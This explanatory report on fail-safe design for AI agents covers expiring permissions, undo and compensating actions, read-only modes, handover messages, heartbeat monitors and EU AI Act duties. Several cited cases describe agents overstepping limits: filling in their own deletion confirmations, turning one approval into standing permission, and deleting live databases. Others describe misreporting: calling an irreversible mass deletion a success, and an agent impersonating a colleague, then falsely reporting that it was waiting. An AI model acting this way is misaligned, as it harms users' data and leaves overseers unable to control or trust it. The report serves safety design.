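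- The model may be able to satisfy the limit itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, asked agents to delete a note with a tool that required a confirmation setting. In all five agent programs that deleted notes without asking the user, the model filled in the confirmation.
- The limit can block the way back. If the new database forbids all deletions, the cleanup program can't remove the copies, much as some pumps' dose limits blocked a line flush that nurses needed.

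*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building whole agents around a rule-enforcing layer separate from the model. It is a perspective paper that sets out a design, so AgentSpec is better evidence that the idea works.

### Permissions that expire

The company could give the agent permission to change records for ten minutes at a time, and renew it only if the last batch passed its check and a supervisor was on duty. If the agent crashed or the supervisor went home, the permission would expire even if nobody noticed. This works like the painkiller pump that runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission.

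Stopping the painkiller at any moment is usually safe, but a permission that expires during a batch leaves customers' records only partly moved. The agent should need a valid permission to start a batch, but not to finish it. The cleanup program needs its own permission, limited to the records in the current batch, so that it can still act after the agent's has expired.

A permission that never expires can end up covering far more than the user meant to allow. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete an unimportant file and, when the agent asked for confirmation, told it to "just do it". The agent saved a note for later sessions that this user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", so a reply about one file became standing permission for almost anything.

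*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that whenever one agent delegates to another, the permission should have a scope, an expiry date and a way to revoke it. The architecture is a draft, and Sharma and Shah state that its figures are illustrative, not test results. The case for expiring permissions therefore rests on reasoning and on experience with other software, not on measurements with agents.

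### Checkpoints, undo and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved record of a system's state before a change, and undoing the change means returning to that state. Actions that can't be undone need a compensating action that makes up for them. If a billing program charges someone twice, the company can send a refund, and if a pump delivers too much of a drug, staff can give the patient an antidote.

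*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses both checkpoints and undo in a group of agents that repair cloud services. Before a repair, the system records the state of the service and scores how bad the fault is. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterwards or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the repair stands.

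The system waits until the end of a repair to judge it because many repairs make things worse before they make them better. In one of the paper's examples, the score (higher is worse) rises from 12 to 18 while the agent takes a machine out of service, then falls to 9. If the agent halted midway, the service would be in a worse state than before the repair began.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions on the same 13 problems.

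| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |

This is good evidence that undo helps, although there were only 13 problems and the agents ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now. The version with undo also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second set. That result is less convincing because in eight of those problems the simulated fault disappeared when the agent restarted the failing part, and many real faults would persist after a restart.

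The method depends on what the score measures. If the score counted only error messages, the system would approve a batch of customers with the wrong bank details. The method also requires every action to be reversible, so STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is difficult in practice and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

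STRATUS also lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, but a company database usually has other users. If a customer updates her address in the new database and the cleanup program then deletes that copy, it deletes the new address too. The company could prevent this by blocking edits to a batch while the agent moves it.

#### When the reply gets lost

If the connection drops, the agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in business tasks such as payments, database changes and file storage. Each trial was paired with a run of the same task without the fault, so the researchers could tell whether an agent had failed to recover or could not do the task at all.

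They compared four responses. The agent could repeat the request, repeat it with an identifying key so that the receiving system could recognize a duplicate, or first check what had happened. In the fourth, the agent's software logged the changes it had requested but couldn't see whether they had gone through. This worked about as well as repeating the request without a key. The table shows results for the first three on four tasks and counts only trials in which the agent succeeded without a fault.

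| When the fault occurred | Repeat | Repeat with a key | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before anything has changed, the agent can safely repeat the request, and extra precautions add little. Checking the current state before retrying helps most when the change is complete and only the reply is missing. Faults during the change are the hardest to handle, and checking first solved them in only one of the four tasks. In another, a leftover lock file prevented the repair. An agent needs a permitted way to repair a half-finished change as well as a way to detect it.

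The keys helped so little partly because most receiving systems ignored them. On the full set of 12 tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, plain repetition after a lost reply led to recovery in 21 percent of the trials that counted and produced duplicates in 58 percent of all trials. When Sah and colleagues kept the same models but made every receiving system recognize the keys, recovery rose to 97 percent and the duplicates disappeared.

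In the customer example, the new database could reject a second record with the same customer number, so repeating a copy command would be harmless. Such a rule prevented every duplicate in one UndoBench task, though the agents, which ran on small models, still completed the task only about half the time.

Keys can also cause errors. Sah and colleagues built theirs from the content of the request, so the system treats two identical requests in one task as the same request. If a customer made two separate $50 payments, the system might drop the second.

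#### What undo doesn't repair

Restoring an agent to an earlier point may not help if it then repeats the same mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on the model's judgments.

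*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can try something else.

Payments, emails and other effects outside the agent are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design proposal, rollback depends on tools that offer compensating actions, such as a way to request a refund for a payment.

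Agents can also cause damage while making repairs. In tests of agents that maintain computer infrastructure, *InfraBench* (2026) reports one case of an agent deleting live copies of a database and one of an agent wiping a machine to force it to rejoin the system after a network fault. A simple cleanup program with a short list of allowed actions is safer for the customer database than letting the agent improvise.

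### Reduced modes

After a failed check, the company could let the agent read both databases but not change them, so that it could still look for the cause and write a report. An insulin pump similarly returns to its preset rate when the glucose sensor fails, although the pump continues its main job and the agent would not.

Some evidence suggests that a read-only agent can still be useful. In STRATUS, the agents that detect and diagnose faults can't change anything. With GPT-4o, they succeeded on 29 of 32 detection problems but found the root cause in only 9 of 26 other problems. Chen and colleagues did not test switching an agent to read-only access after a fault.

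The agent must not enter this mode until the cleanup program has finished. If it loses the ability to change records while a batch is half-moved, the customers stay in both databases.

Another option is to let an agent take only reversible steps on its own. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may isolate an email by itself but needs a person's approval to wipe data. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) likewise recommends conservative defaults such as monitoring only. Both papers describe designs.

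Reversible steps can still cause harm. Suppose the company lets the customer agent copy records but not delete them, because only copying is easy to reverse. By midnight the agent could have put thousands of people in both databases. The company has to ask what happens if the agent takes the allowed steps and nobody does the rest.

Reduced modes also fail if they rely on wrong labels. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets developers label their tools as read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 agent applications. They calculated that if every application asked for approval except when a tool carried such a label, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4 percent of the pairs because it was mislabeled. Giving the agent a database account that can't write is more reliable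 than trusting a label.

### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over needs to know where the data is, what the agent was doing and how much time is left. If the model stopped responding during batch 38, a useful message might report:

- 3,700 customers are in the new database and 6,200 in the old one
- in batch 38, 25 customers are in the new database and 75 are in both
- the agent's access is off
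- billing starts in 50 minutes, and the cleanup program can finish the batch in one.

The FDA recommends much the same for closed-loop pumps that change mode.

The figures should come from the databases because the model's own account may be wrong. In a test case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation, then presented the result as a success.

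Sometimes the account doesn't come from the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. A supervisor reading only that answer would not have known about the crash.

Agents can avoid some emergencies by asking the right question earlier. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when it needs permission and when it needs a fact. An agent that is unsure which customers count as "inactive", for example, needs a definition. If it asks "May I continue?", the supervisor may say yes without realizing that anything is unclear. The right choice isn't always obvious to people either. Three people labeled the benchmark's 156 scenarios, and in seven of them each chose a different label.

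#### If nobody answers

Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 programs and toolkits for running agents. By default, 32 of them have no approval step for ordinary tool calls. Some tools are designed to ask the user for confirmation before a destructive action, but they depend on the agent program to pass on the question. If the program can't do so, 30 of the 168 such tools proceed without confirmation, 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply, and 38 block the action.

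Making every destructive tool refuse would be safer, but it would currently make many of them unusable. Yao and colleagues estimate that 71 percent of the tool-application pairs would end in a refusal, including some in which the user had already approved the action in the application.

Having the applications ask more often has a drawback too, because many needless requests could teach people to approve without reading, just as nurses learn to override soft limits. Under the rule based on labels, users would get a request in 83 percent of pairs involving tools that had looked destructive but weren't, up from 33 percent.

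For the customer database, refusing to delete the originals is not enough, because it leaves 100 people in both databases. The company should decide beforehand that the cleanup program will remove the copies if nobody answers by a certain time. The supervisor could see this plan along with the request. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the user the steps before they approve it. The system doesn't simulate everything the action would change, so the result could still surprise the user.

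### An independent heartbeat and stop

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a program is still working. The agent's software could send one every ten seconds to a separate monitor, which would do the same job as a pump's watchdog timer. After two minutes without a heartbeat, the monitor would cancel the agent's access to both databases, end any programs the agent had started, and run the cleanup program.

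The monitor should run on a different computer from the agent and have its own login details, so that one fault doesn't disable both. It also shouldn't rely on the agent to stop itself, because a frozen agent can't respond.

The times have to fit the deadline. If a batch takes up to 40 seconds, the monitor needs two minutes to notice a failure, and cleanup takes one minute, then:

latest safe start = midnight − (40 + 120 + 60) seconds = 11:56:20 p.m.

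A sensible company would stop starting new batches well before that, perhaps at 11:45, so that a person could step in if the cleanup also failed.

An agent can keep sending a heartbeat while making no progress. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was running would have detected no problem. The heartbeat should therefore depend on progress, such as another batch passing its check.

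Of the same 95 failed runs, 72 percent contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. An alarm that only adds a message to the agent's conversation may therefore have no effect, which is a good reason to connect the monitor directly to the cleanup program.

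A monitor can also stop an agent that is working properly. If the model usually answers in ten seconds but occasionally takes three minutes, a two-minute limit will interrupt it when nothing is wrong. That does little harm in this example, because the cleanup program restores order and the agent can start the batch again.

There is less test evidence for heartbeats in agents than for undo. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes "guardian agents" that watch the main one, and guarantees about how quickly people can interrupt it. Nowaczyk suggests a "safe-halt path" in which the agent takes no action, explains the problem briefly and calls a person. This suits his example, an agent about to change the settings of an overheating vehicle, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet, but it would not suit an agent that had already copied half a batch.

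The company can test its own arrangements without waiting for researchers. It could load both databases with invented customers and cause each of the five faults during copying, checking and deleting. After each of these 15 tests, it would count the customers that were in both databases or in neither. It should also switch off the monitor once to find out whether anyone notices.

### What EU law and agent standards require

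The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both stopping and backup for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that froze the customer agent right after copying would arguably not meet this requirement. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what counts as one for each use.

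Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is one way to comply rather than a separate duty.

The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that only moves customer records probably falls outside it, even though it could charge thousands of people twice.

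Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, with another year for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the amended text of the Act before relying on any of them.

Technical standards for agents are less demanding. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but according to Yao and colleagues it doesn't require programs to enforce this. It also doesn't specify whether a tool should proceed or refuse when it can't ask anyone. They suggest letting an agent program declare that it obtains human approval. Tools could then refuse when a program doesn't declare this, without also blocking actions that a person has already approved.
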